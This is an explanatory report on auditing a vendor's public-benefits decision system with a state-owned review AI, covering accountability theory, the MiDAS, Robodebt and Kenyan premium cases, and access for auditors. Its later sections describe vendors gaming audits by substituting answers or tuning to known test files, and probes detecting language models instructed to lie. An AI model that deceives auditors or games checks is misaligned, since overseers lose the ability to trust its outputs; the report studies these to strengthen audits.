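# Checking a vendor's AI decision system with a state-owned AI

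## Who checks whom, and on whose behalf

A decision system is software that decides, or recommends a decision, about a person or a firm under a public rule, such as whether a household qualifies for housing support, whether a building plan meets the code, or which restaurant an inspector should visit next. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) notes that public bodies buy most of their AI systems from private companies. The company that builds the system, and usually runs it, is the vendor. A public body that wants to know whether the vendor's system decides properly can ask the vendor, hire an auditor or have its own staff reread the files. It can also run a second AI model over the vendor's decisions and look into the cases where the two disagree. That second model is a review AI, whether the state or someone else owns it.

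The purpose of such a check is accountability. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines the word more narrowly than popular use does, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be one person, such as a minister or a journalist, or an institution, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

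Scholars have disagreed about whether the last element is necessary. Some hold that reporting, questioning and judging are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He prefers the milder word "consequences", since ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still win redress. The body that exposes a fault need not be the one that acts on it. For example, an audit office may report waste, and parliament may then press the minister.

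By Bovens's standard, publication alone is not accountability, because a vendor could post its source code online and never have to answer a question about it. Running a review AI is not enough either. The AI can help a forum ask better questions, but it cannot compel an explanation or withhold a payment. If it flags four hundred wrong refusals and no claimant, official or court can make anyone answer for them, no one has become more accountable.

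### The vendor, the state and the people decided about

The vendor answers to the public body that bought the system, mostly through the contract. The public body answers to the people the system makes decisions about, and to the courts and legislators who can act for them, because officials remain responsible for decisions that purchased software shapes. A check designed only to hold the vendor accountable to the public body can fail to hold the public body accountable to those people. For example, an agency under pressure to save money might be content with a system that refuses too many people.

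The state's own position is harder to pin down, since it can be buyer, regulator and wrongdoer at once. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses a conventional classification of audits that helps with the first two roles. A company conducts a first-party audit of its own product. A contractual counterparty, or someone it hires, conducts a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body conducts a third-party audit. So a city that tests software for bias before buying it is a second party, while the US Food and Drug Administration is a third party when it examines a medical AI tool before the tool goes on sale. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, reports in *Algorithmic audit* that some of its members have also audited algorithmic systems, in formal cases that led to enforcement.

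*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) illustrates the third role with the Dutch education agency DUO. In 2024, a minister apologised on the government's behalf for DUO's discriminatory algorithm. External auditors had established the discrimination using data and documents that DUO itself supplied.

It therefore matters which part of the state runs the review. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a proposal for US agencies, suggests audit units inside the agencies that use AI, with the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor) and the inspectors general as outside checks. It would also have a central body focus on the systems with the greatest impact, so that software for denying welfare benefits gets far more scrutiny than a website chatbot. An inspector general did not choose the vendor and does not have to defend the purchase. The agency's own unit has easier access to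 the files, but a bad finding would embarrass its own agency.

### Which AI counts as the state's own

People use "government AI" for three different arrangements. A public body may train its own model. It may run an open-weight model on state machines. The developer of such a model has released its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Or the public body may license a vendor's model, which typically stays on servers that the vendor or a cloud company controls. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a design for agencies that score grant applications with AI, allows for all three.

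A state-owned AI is a model whose weights a public body holds and runs on machines it controls, regardless of who trained it. The first two arrangements meet that definition, but the licensed model does not, even if it carries the agency's branding.

A government has more control over a model it owns than one it licenses. The supplier of a licensed model may replace it between monthly checks, which may leave the agency unable to repeat its own results. Either side can also end the arrangement for reasons unrelated to the audit. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government holding the weights does not depend on a vendor's policies or finances, since no vendor can withdraw what the government already has. The paper is a single-author preprint defending a broad thesis, but this point is nearly true by definition. Its main example is the US government's decision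 in February 2026 to designate Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk and exclude it from government contracts, which Anthropic challenged in court. An inspector general using a licensed Claude model for reviews would have had to replace it. However, owning the reviewing model does not make it independent of the system it reviews, because a model the state downloads may share its origins with the vendor's.

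### Self-assessment, paid audit and adversarial audit

The simplest check is to ask the vendor. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, gives vendors a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about how their system works, what data trained it and how well it performs. Kuehnert and colleagues scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. On training data, 22 of the 39 received the lowest possible score. Performance results were missing from 21, although 18 of those mentioned a metric. The figures that did appear were hard to interpret, such as a claim of 90% response accuracy "based on internal testing". No vendor reported a test on a public dataset.

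These numbers measure what vendors disclose, and a vendor may have good test results that it prefers to keep from competitors. In the interviews, vendors spoke of legal exposure and of the FactSheet as a way to reach customers. Whether or not good results exist, the buyer cannot rely on tests it hasn't been shown.

Hiring an auditor helps less when the audited company pays the fee. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. Self-review ranks lowest, followed by review by a second team in the same reporting line, and then by a separate organisation that the audited company pays. The highest grade goes to an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays, and who has enforceable rights of access. Audited companies pay for most third-party audits of algorithms today. The US government accepts the same arrangement for cloud services. *The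 Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) reports that cloud companies pay the "independent" assessors who verify the security of their services for US agencies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends safeguards from finance that would reduce the fee's influence but not remove it, such as public registers of conflicts of interest and waiting periods before an auditor's staff can join an audited firm.

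Public auditors have weaknesses of their own. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing arrangements in nine industries and gives an idealised profile of each kind of auditor. An auditor chosen by the company it audits can add staff quickly, but has reason to be lenient to win the next contract. A public body works under public scrutiny and can obtain access by legal mandate, but its resources are inflexible. It can also miss problems. Raji and colleagues point out that before 2019 the US standards institute NIST regularly tested facial recognition products without measuring differences between demographic groups. When it did measure them, it found that some products were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

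In an adversarial audit, the auditor has different interests from the party it examines and does not take that party's word. Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) reserves the term for audits conducted without any cooperation from the developers. The broader definition suits a public buyer, which can require cooperation in the contract and still refuse to accept the vendor's accuracy figure until it has worked out the correct decisions itself from the case files.

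Whether a buyer's audit is adversarial depends on the question being examined. The agency and the vendor have opposed interests over whether the vendor has earned its fee, but if the question is whether the agency has been treating claimants unlawfully for two years, both would probably like the answer to be no. Raji and colleagues see acute potential for conflicts of interest in second-party audits as well as in first-party ones.

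With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and see the outputs. That is enough for some useful experiments, such as submitting the same claim twice with only the claimant's race changed to see whether the recommendation changes. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the system's internals, such as the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that black-box methods can work even when the provider offers little cooperation, but that access to weights or source code permits a deeper audit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* treats black-box access as insufficient for a rigorous audit.

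Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations that look inside a model, partly because the information is so sensitive. They suggest that private auditors under public oversight could handle much of the black-box testing. Their advice concerns the most advanced general-purpose models. For benefits software, the reason to use public auditors is more the legal power over the people affected than the danger of the model itself.

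### The Etzioni proposal

The idea that AI should check AI predates current language models. *Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) proposed dividing AI programs into operational ones, which do the work, and oversight ones, called AI Guardians, which would keep the operational programs within the law. Amitai Etzioni was a professor at George Washington University, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

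The Etzionis' central example is a bank that buys a program to decide on loans. The bank requires that the program not use race or any stand-in for it, such as a postal code. Rejected applicants nevertheless show a court that the program turned down African Americans whose credit scores were as good as those of white applicants it approved. The court can establish the harm, but not whether programmers deliberately included race or the program found a substitute for it in the data. A human expert witness could not tell by examining the program either. The Etzionis suggest that an "interrogator" AI could find out.

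The Etzionis give three reasons why people cannot oversee AI programs unaided. The programs keep learning after launch, so a test on the first day is poor evidence of how they will behave on the hundredth. They are opaque, sometimes even to the people who built them, and they make a great many decisions without human involvement. The first reason is weaker for a benefits system whose vendor freezes the model between releases, although each new release raises the same problem. The Etzionis also claim that AI overseers have two advantages over human ones. An AI needs a tiny fraction of the time and resources, and it is less likely to violate the privacy or trade secrets of those it reviews, because it has no interests of its own. The saving in time is easy to believe, but the argument about interests leaves out the people who write the review AI's instructions and decide which of its findings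 to pursue.

One objection is that the overseer would have to be cleverer than the system it oversees. In a companion piece, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), the Etzionis respond that a household circuit breaker is reliable even though it is far simpler than the wiring it protects. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a breaker responds to one physical quantity with a known limit, whereas a benefit decision can be wrong in law, in fact or in arithmetic.

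They admit that they have no new answer to the question of who guards the guardians, which they say has "never been answered well". They fall back on an off-switch for both kinds of program and human authority over both. In *AI auditing AI*, a more recent essay on the same idea for government readers, Shark warns that managers may trust "AI-certified AI" too readily, and also leaves the final decision to human judgement.

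Neither Etzioni paper reports an experiment, and practice has not obviously caught up. A brief search of news reports and research papers in October 2026 turned up no documented case of a state-owned AI formally auditing a vendor's decision system, though one may exist without publicity. Shark mentions government pilots in algorithmic auditing but names none. What does exist resembles the idea in one respect or another:

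- The watchdog of the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, questionnaires and other inspection data, as Graham (2026), in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*, reports. The auditor is public, but the model is a licensed commercial product and the audits concern healthcare facilities.
- *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) sketches an "AI Public Decision Auditor" that would monitor the stream of decisions the Greek government publishes. The dataset exists; the auditor is a research direction.
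- Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026) covers a losing bidder for a $450 million contract, who alleges that an Army AI tool invented a weakness in its proposal. The Government Accountability Office had agreed that the Army assigned the weakness in error, but found the error harmless. The use of AI by the evaluation board remains an allegation.

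The Army dispute is about a bid, but a vendor whose decision system fails a review by a state's AI would have good reason to make the same complaint and to demand to know what the AI did and who checked it.

### An invented agency

In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency pays a vendor for a system that decides 10,000 claims a month. The agency issues the decisions in its own name. It plans to check them with a language model that it runs on its own machines, which makes the reviewer a state-owned AI and the check a second-party audit.

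If a caseworker needed half an hour to recheck one claim, rechecking all 10,000 each month would take 5,000 hours, or about 36 full-time staff at 140 hours each. The invented agency could estimate the system's error rate to within about five percentage points by rechecking a random sample of 400 claims, which would take some 200 hours. But that would leave 9,600 files unread each month, and the estimate would not help a claimant whose wrongly refused application was among them. The agency wants its model to read every file and find such claimants.

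## Turning accountability into claims that can be tested

A language model cannot usefully answer whether a vendor's system is accountable, because much of what accountability requires in Bovens's sense is not in any file the model could read. The invented agency's files may contain every refusal letter, but they cannot show whether a tribunal will hear a claimant next month or whether the agency will dock the vendor's fee. The account an actor owes also depends on who is asking. A court may want the legal basis for one refusal, and an auditor the error rate for a year. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, apply Bovens's list of five relationships to automated decisions: political accountability to elected representatives, legal to courts, administrative to auditors and regulators, professional to peers, and social to civil society and individuals.

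*Can AI be Auditable?* describes an audit as a comparison of conduct with standards set beforehand. The word "accountable" supplies no such standard, so a model asked to apply it would have to make one up, and nobody could say whether its verdict was right. The buyer therefore has to break the word into claims that a file, a calculation or an experiment could prove false. If the claims hold, outsiders can understand why a decision came out as it did and identify who is responsible for it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* calls this scrutability and treats it as a precondition for accountability.

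### Procedural regularity

The most precise of these claims comes from a team of computer scientists and lawyers. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, define procedural regularity as making decisions under an announced set of rules and applying those rules consistently in each case. They break it into four assurances:

- The authority used the same policy or rule for every decision.
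- It specified the policy fully, and recorded it reliably, before it knew whom the decisions would affect.
- A reviewer can reproduce each decision from the policy and the inputs.
- If a decision needs a random input, no interested party controls it.

An agency that could change its rule after seeing the month's applications might write it to exclude a particular claimant, then apply it consistently. Random inputs matter when a system selects claims for home visits by lot, because an unchecked official could repeat the draw until it picked the desired name. They also matter for systems built on language models, which often choose each word by a weighted random draw. Unless the vendor fixes or records that draw, a rerun may give a different decision, and a reviewer could mistake the random difference for a change in the rule.

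Publishing the rule does not prove any of this. Kroll and colleagues point out that people can read a published rule and still wonder whether it produced the decision in their own case. Logs are weak evidence too, because someone with access can falsify them. Testers can try only a small share of the possible inputs, and the results reveal little about the rest. Rice's theorem sets a mathematical limit as well: no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour.

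The theorem also applies to a review AI, because it is a program too. But the invented agency can check this month's 10,000 decisions one by one, which is easier than predicting the system's response to every possible claim. The result covers only those decisions, so the agency has to repeat the work next month.

### Reviewability

Many faults arise before a system processes its first claim. Cobbe and colleagues draw on English administrative law, which treats decision-making as a process that starts well before the decision and extends to its consequences. They propose reviewability, which means keeping the records from each stage that a later reviewer will need. The stages include commissioning the system, choosing the training data, building and testing the model, making individual decisions, and investigating complaints. The records cover people as well as software, including who approved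 the purchase and what they assumed about the claimants.

Cobbe and colleagues argue that an explanation of the model cannot replace these records, because problems often come from the system's purpose or the assumptions behind its use. For example, a perfect account of how a model weighed a claimant's income would not show that officials had connected the model to last year's income data. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for gaps that arise because nobody realised a fact would matter later.

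More documentation does not always help. An organisation can give reviewers more than they can read, deliberately or through carelessness, and reviewers working from incomplete records can end up examining the wrong part of the process. A review AI should reduce the first problem because it can read far more pages than a caseworker, but it cannot recover a conversation that nobody wrote down.

### The table of claims

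Procedural regularity supplies the table's claim about rules, and reviewability the claim about records. The other four claims concern reasons, errors, groups and appeals.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What a review AI can do | What only people can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system applies the same rule to everyone | The dated rule, and the inputs and output of each decision | Recompute every decision and list the mismatches | Whether the rule is lawful and fair, and whether an exception was justified |
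| The stated reason is the operative reason | The reason given to the claimant, the facts on file, and reruns with the relevant fact changed | Look for evidence behind each reason and draft the altered files for the reruns | Whether the reason is sufficient in law |
| Error rates are within a limit | Correct decisions that someone has worked out independently for a sample | Flag probable errors in every file | What counts as an error, how many are tolerable, and the right answer in disputed cases |
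| The system treats like cases alike across groups | Group data, and matched cases or paired test files | Find similar cases with different outcomes and compare error rates | Which groups and differences matter, and which measure of fairness to use |
| Every decision leaves a complete record | A list of required items and a separate count of decisions issued | Find missing or contradictory items | What the record must contain, and who answers for a gap |
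| An appeal changes wrong outcomes | Appeal rulings, later payments, and a sample of decisions that nobody appealed | Trace each ruling to a payment and find similar refusals | The appeal itself, and the remedy |

A reason is operative if it produced the decision. Suppose a refusal letter cites income above the limit. The agency can resubmit the file with only the income changed, to an amount below the limit. If the system still refuses, either the letter is misleading or the claimant failed on a second ground that the letter omitted. This test matters most when one component decides and another writes the letter, because a language model can produce a plausible reason without access to the real one.

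The claim about error rates depends on how the agency counts errors, and the claim about records depends on the agency's legal right to obtain them.

### The GAO framework as a checklist

The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a framework for agencies and their auditors, lists 31 key practices under four headings: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Comparing the six claims with this list is a good way to find what they leave out.

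Under governance, GAO expects clear goals, assigned responsibilities and compliance with the law. The same-rule claim doesn't test whether the rule itself is lawful, so the agency has to check that separately. The data heading covers the reliability of inputs and the dependencies between data streams. If the tax office sends a wrong income figure, the vendor's system and the review AI can both calculate correctly from it and agree on the wrong answer. The agency therefore has to compare some of its inputs with payslips or bank records.

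The claims about errors and groups fit best under the performance heading, where GAO wants metrics to be "precise, consistent, and reproducible". Monitoring includes deciding in advance how much the data and the model may drift, and recording any corrections. A vendor's update can also raise a legal question. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes a trigger for when changing a model amounts to amending the rule it applies. The agency would then have to give the public a new process.

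GAO's checklist has its own gap. None of the 31 practices, as its summary lists them, mentions an appeal by the person affected.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS, which private contractors helped to develop, to detect fraud in claims for unemployment benefits. Justia's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a federal court's opinion in a suit against the contractors, describes MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It used logic trees, which are fixed branching rules. It automatically flagged a discrepancy, sent a questionnaire, made a finding of fraud and began collecting the money. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the appeal court's later summary, confirms that either failing to return the questionnaire or selecting certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud.

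The best figures come from the state's own completed review, Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It covers 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which people received a fraud penalty and did not appeal. The computer alone decided 40,195 of them, and the state reversed 85% of those findings, or about 34,000. An investigator also handled the other 22,589, of which the state reversed 44%. The often-quoted figure of 93%, which appears in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. Human involvement seems to have reduced errors, although 44% is still a high error rate and the investigators may have received different kinds of cases.

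In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. An audit that counted only overpayments would have marked many of these findings as correct, because the error was in the finding of intent.

The claim about stated reasons failed most clearly. Claimants received notices that said they had intentionally misled the agency or concealed information. The complaint summarised in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* alleges that these notices gave no factual basis, and that the questionnaires had a ten-day deadline and sometimes went to online accounts that claimants no longer used. In such cases the notices gave deceit as the reason, when the actual reason was that the claimant had not replied. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*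 (2016) reports the state auditor's finding that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them.

The claims about error rates and appeals also failed. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total. Tens of thousands of wrong findings remained among the cases that nobody had appealed, so statistics on appeal outcomes would have left them out. The same-rule claim may well have held, since a logic tree treats every unreturned questionnaire alike.

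A review AI would very probably have caught the problem if someone had asked it to find the evidence of intent behind each finding. A simple database query could have counted the findings that were based on a missing reply. But if the agency had given the AI the logic tree and asked only whether MiDAS followed it, MiDAS might have passed.

Michigan had also hired a company, CSG, to run a project office responsible for overseeing MiDAS, and the claimants later sued CSG along with the software companies. The state eventually banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. Compensation took longer. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024.

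### Robodebt's unlawful rule

The Michigan complaint also alleges that MiDAS spread a claimant's income evenly over the weeks of a quarter, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. Australia used a similar method in Robodebt, a debt-recovery scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, averaged it over fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher and the person did not provide evidence explaining the difference, the government could demand repayment.

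Suppose someone received benefits for the first half of the year and then earned A$26,000 in the second half. Averaging that income over the year assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the person correctly reported no earnings, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000.

Entitlement under Australian law depended on income in each fortnight, so an annual average could not by itself prove a debt. The government conceded this in the Federal Court in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

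The averaging rule was itself unlawful, so checking that the system applied it consistently would not have revealed the problem. A review AI that applied the same formula to the same tax records would have reproduced the government's figures and reported few or no errors. Testing the claim about error rates would have exposed the fault only if the reviewers had defined a correct debt as the amount owed under the statute, based on the person's actual fortnightly pay. Checking conformity to a rule cannot test the rule itself. A more capable model would not remove this limit, because it comes from the question the model is given.

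A review AI given the statute and a sample of payslips could plausibly have reported that the formula and the law gave different results. A court would still have had to settle what the law required. It is also unclear whether another warning would have changed much. The royal commission into the scheme found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging did not comply with the legislation.

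### Kenya's health premiums

A more recent case comes from Kenya, where the Social Health Authority charges informal workers 2.75% of their income for health insurance. Few of them have payslips or tax records, so a statistical model estimates their income from 43 variables, such as roof material and toilet type. The model predicts income poorly, especially for the poor. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined it for more than ten months with Africa Uncensored and *The Guardian*. The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026) relays the investigation's account of critically ill people who could not get treatment because they had not paid the amount the system set.

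The authority disclosed the model's formula and variables only after the ombudsman ordered it to respond. It withheld the weights, so the reporters rebuilt the model. They fitted one linear regression for urban households and another for rural ones, using 80% of the households in the national survey that the authority said it had used. They then compared the predictions for the remaining 20% with those households' recorded consumption, which served as the measure of income.

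Among the poorest households, the rebuilt model overestimated consumption for 80% and predicted it correctly for 16%. It placed 39% of households from the poorest two-fifths of the population above that group. It underestimated consumption for more than 60% of the wealthiest households.

This pattern arises because regression pulls predictions towards the average. The rural model explained 46% of the variation in consumption, so on the logarithmic scale it uses, a household's predicted consumption is on average only about 46% as far from the mean as its true consumption. For a rural household that consumes half the typical amount, the model would predict about 73% of the typical amount (0.5^0.46), and the household would pay a premium about 45% too high. The urban model explained 66% of the variation, so a comparable urban household would be overcharged by about 27%.

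The same-rule claim can be true here while the claim about error rates is false. Equal treatment across groups is also doubtful, because poor households with electricity and poor households made up mostly of women were more likely than other poor households to be wrongly classified as not poor.

Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the findings have limits. The rebuilt model may differ from the real one, and people may describe their homes differently on the official registration form than they did in the survey. Bosire reports in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions* that the authority defends the model as designed to ensure fairness, equity and sustainability.

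A review AI with the survey data could have run the same test before launch. IDinsight, a consultancy the authority hired, had already warned that the model was inequitable for low-income households, and Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues report that insiders described officials ignoring warnings throughout the design and rollout. But IDinsight's suggested replacement did worse in the reporters' test, placing 47% of low-income households in the correct income band, compared with 54% for the original. A reviewer can therefore identify a real fault and still recommend a change that makes the model worse. People also have to decide which errors matter most. Because the reform had promised healthcare for everyone, the reporters concentrated on poor households that the model classified as better off.

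### The claims for the invented agency

The hypothetical benefits agency writes its claims from the statute, because a review AI working from the vendor's specification would repeat any misreading of the law in it. The statute grants the benefit to households whose income in the month of the claim is below a limit that depends on household size. Before the first check, a lawyer from outside the purchasing team compares the specification with the statute and signs an opinion. A specification that averaged income over a quarter would fail this comparison.

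The agency then adopts six claims:

- The vendor's system applies the same version of the rule to every claim that the version covers.
- The file supports the reason in each refusal letter, and changing the relevant fact changes the decision unless the letter gives another sufficient ground.
- No more than 200 of the month's 10,000 decisions are wrong under the statute. The agency reports wrong refusals and wrong awards separately.
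- Paired test files that differ only in the claimant's sex or ethnic origin receive the same decision.
- Each file contains the inputs, the rule version, the reason and the name of an official who can answer for the decision. The number of files matches the number of decision letters sent.
- Each successful appeal leads to a corrected payment within 30 days, and the agency rechecks similar refusals that nobody appealed.

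The review AI can check all 10,000 files for unsupported reasons, probable errors and missing records, but staff have to run the paired files through the vendor's system, and appeals officers have to hear the claimants. The limit of 200 is a policy choice that a named public official has to set and defend, because a system could wrongly refuse 200 eligible households every month and still stay within the limit if it made no other errors.

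## Getting access, records and test data from the vendor

Most of the invented agency's six claims depend on material the vendor holds. The agency has the application files and copies of its own letters, but the vendor's servers hold the record of which model and rule version produced each decision. A review AI with only the agency's records could find refusals that look wrong under the statute, but it couldn't tell whether the vendor had replaced the model halfway through the month.

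The agency should ask for access before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another vendor. It needs:

- The right to submit files of its own to the system that decides real claims, and to see the decisions. The paired tests for sex and ethnic origin depend on this.
- A log of every decision, with the inputs as the system received them, the versions of the rule and the model, the result, and any later change by a person. The agency also needs proof that nobody has edited the log.
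- Notice of each new version, and the means to run old ones, so that staff can repeat a March decision in September.
- Documents about how the vendor designed, trained and tested the system, and for some questions a view of the model's internals.
- Test files that the vendor has never seen.

Vendors and auditors argue most about the internals.

### The dispute over black-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who see only a system's inputs and outputs miss too much. They have to guess which inputs to try, and they overlook rare failures. They also cannot study the system's parts separately, so if a filter catches a faulty model's worst answers, they cannot tell from the outputs how faulty the model is. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying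 flaw.

Auditors can also be given a level of access between the two extremes. Grey-box access gives them some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. A developer can also let them run any analysis they like on a model without letting them copy it. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including source code, training data, design documents and the developer's own test results. Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with large general-purpose models. They want full access partly so that auditors can retrain a model slightly and see whether harmful abilities emerge, a test that matters little for housing support.

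*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access, the ability to query the trained model, as the minimum for a meaningful audit, but accepts that some audits need more. Auditors need the trained model because the training data, training procedure and architecture cannot show how the finished system behaves. The same data, for example, can produce many different models, depending on the developer's other choices. Querying the model also costs relatively little, works the same way after the vendor redesigns the system, and exposes fewer trade secrets.

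In one of the paper's examples, Facebook's ranking formula around 2017 gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes". This promoted emotional posts, and the company's data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, but an auditor who had read the formula could have questioned it at once. A benefits vendor could similarly train its model to treat an overpayment as five times worse than a wrongful refusal, and an auditor would probably discover this sooner from the design documents than from the decisions.

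Despite their different conclusions, both papers support query access and see value in documents. They differ mostly over how much access should be the default. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* claims that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That is true only if the vendor answers the auditor's queries with the same system it uses for everyone else.

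### Three experiments on access, data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much each kind of access helps. In each experiment, they trained a probe, a small neural network that performs one audit task, and varied access, data (the number of queries) and compute (the number of parameters in the probe). Access ranged from the model's answer alone to its hidden layers, where it computes intermediate values. They ran every combination 64 times.

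The first experiment was about the fairness gap, the difference between a model's average prediction for two groups:

gap = | average of f(x) in group 1 − average of f(x) in group 0 |

Here f(x) is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, so a system that approves 70% of one group and 55% of the other has a gap of 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five input features, rewarding the gap in some and penalising it in others to produce a wide range of gaps. The probe received 4 to 100 queries with the classifier's answers, half from each group, and estimated the gap for classifiers outside its training set.

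More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 in probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This small effect makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can calculate it.

If the hypothetical agency compares approval rates in two groups of 50 claims, and each rate is near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points. With 5,000 claims in each group, it falls to about 2 points.

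The second experiment simulated a developer who cheats by returning the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor submitted. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers. To make each substitution hard to spot, they used the nearest input that received the opposite answer with similar confidence. The probe had to separate honest responses from substituted ones.

The researchers scored the detector by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen substituted response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.50.

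When the probe was given only the yes-or-no answer, it scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score behind the answer raised this by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by a further 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, bringing the average to about 0.69. That is far from reliable, although the average includes audits with a single query and probes with only 500 parameters. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

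For the third experiment, Goyal and colleagues used four openly released language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The test data came from Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies. The models were first asked to tell the truth or instructed to deceive, then asked whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

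Here the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC most, by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90. A probe with both that layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts.

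The probes did much worse on types of lie they had not been trained on, such as denying knowledge of something when a user expressed a harmful intention. With all the data and full access, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the trained type and 0.67 on new types. The worst results were for lies in which a model's answer under pressure differed from its answer under neutral conditions, where the probes for two models scored 0.49 and 0.47. Extra transcripts made performance on new types slightly worse on average. The probes may have learned to detect traces of the instruction to deceive. An agency should therefore not accept a vendor's lie detector as evidence that refusal letters are truthful unless someone has tested it on refusal letters.

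These results support parts of both 2024 papers. More queries help an auditor compare outcomes between groups more than access to internals does. Outputs alone were useless for catching substituted answers, as Casper and colleagues would expect. Most of the gain in detecting lies came from access to a single layer, which is grey-box access. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to weights, training data, documents or logs, so they leave much of the case for deeper access untested. For example, documents alone could have exposed Robodebt's averaging formula.

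The numbers should not be copied directly into a contract either. Two of the three experiments used tiny classifiers on synthetic data, while a benefits system may have hundreds of input fields. Some of the results come from the best of 64 runs, so they overstate how well the probes usually perform, although a better audit method might achieve more with the same resources. The auditor was always a small trained network. A language model that reads case files works differently, and researchers have tested such auditors separately.

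### Test files the vendor cannot recognise

The second experiment suggests making test files hard to tell from real ones. The agency can work out the right answer to a test file from the statute, but a cheating vendor that recognizes the file would make sure to return that answer. The agency should therefore send test files through the ordinary channel, mixed with real claims and spread over several weeks, because two nearly identical applications on the same morning would stand out.

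Paired files are easy to prepare because nobody has to work out the correct decision. If the agency submits 300 pairs that resemble real claims and finds no differences in the decisions, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such pairs would get different decisions (0.99^300 is about 0.05). At 10,000 claims a month, almost 100 could still be affected.

A test file loses some of its value once the vendor has processed it, because the vendor may keep a copy and adjust the system to it, either deliberately or during routine retraining. The agency therefore has to write new files regularly, and it should never send the vendor the worked-out answers.

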